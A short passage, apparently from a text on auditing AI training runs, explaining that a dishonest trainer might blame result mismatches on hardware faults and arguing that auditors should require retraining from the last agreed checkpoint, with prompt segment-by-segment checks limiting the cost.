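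A dishonest trainer can also plausibly blame a mismatch on a hardware fault. An auditor can ask to repeat the disputed segment on the GPU that the trainer blames, but a genuine fault may not recur. It is safer to require the trainer to retrain from the last checkpoint that both sides agree on, whatever caused the mismatch. The trainer then repeats only a few hours of training if the auditor checks each segment soon after it is finished, but could have to repeat most of the run if the audit starts after the run has ended.
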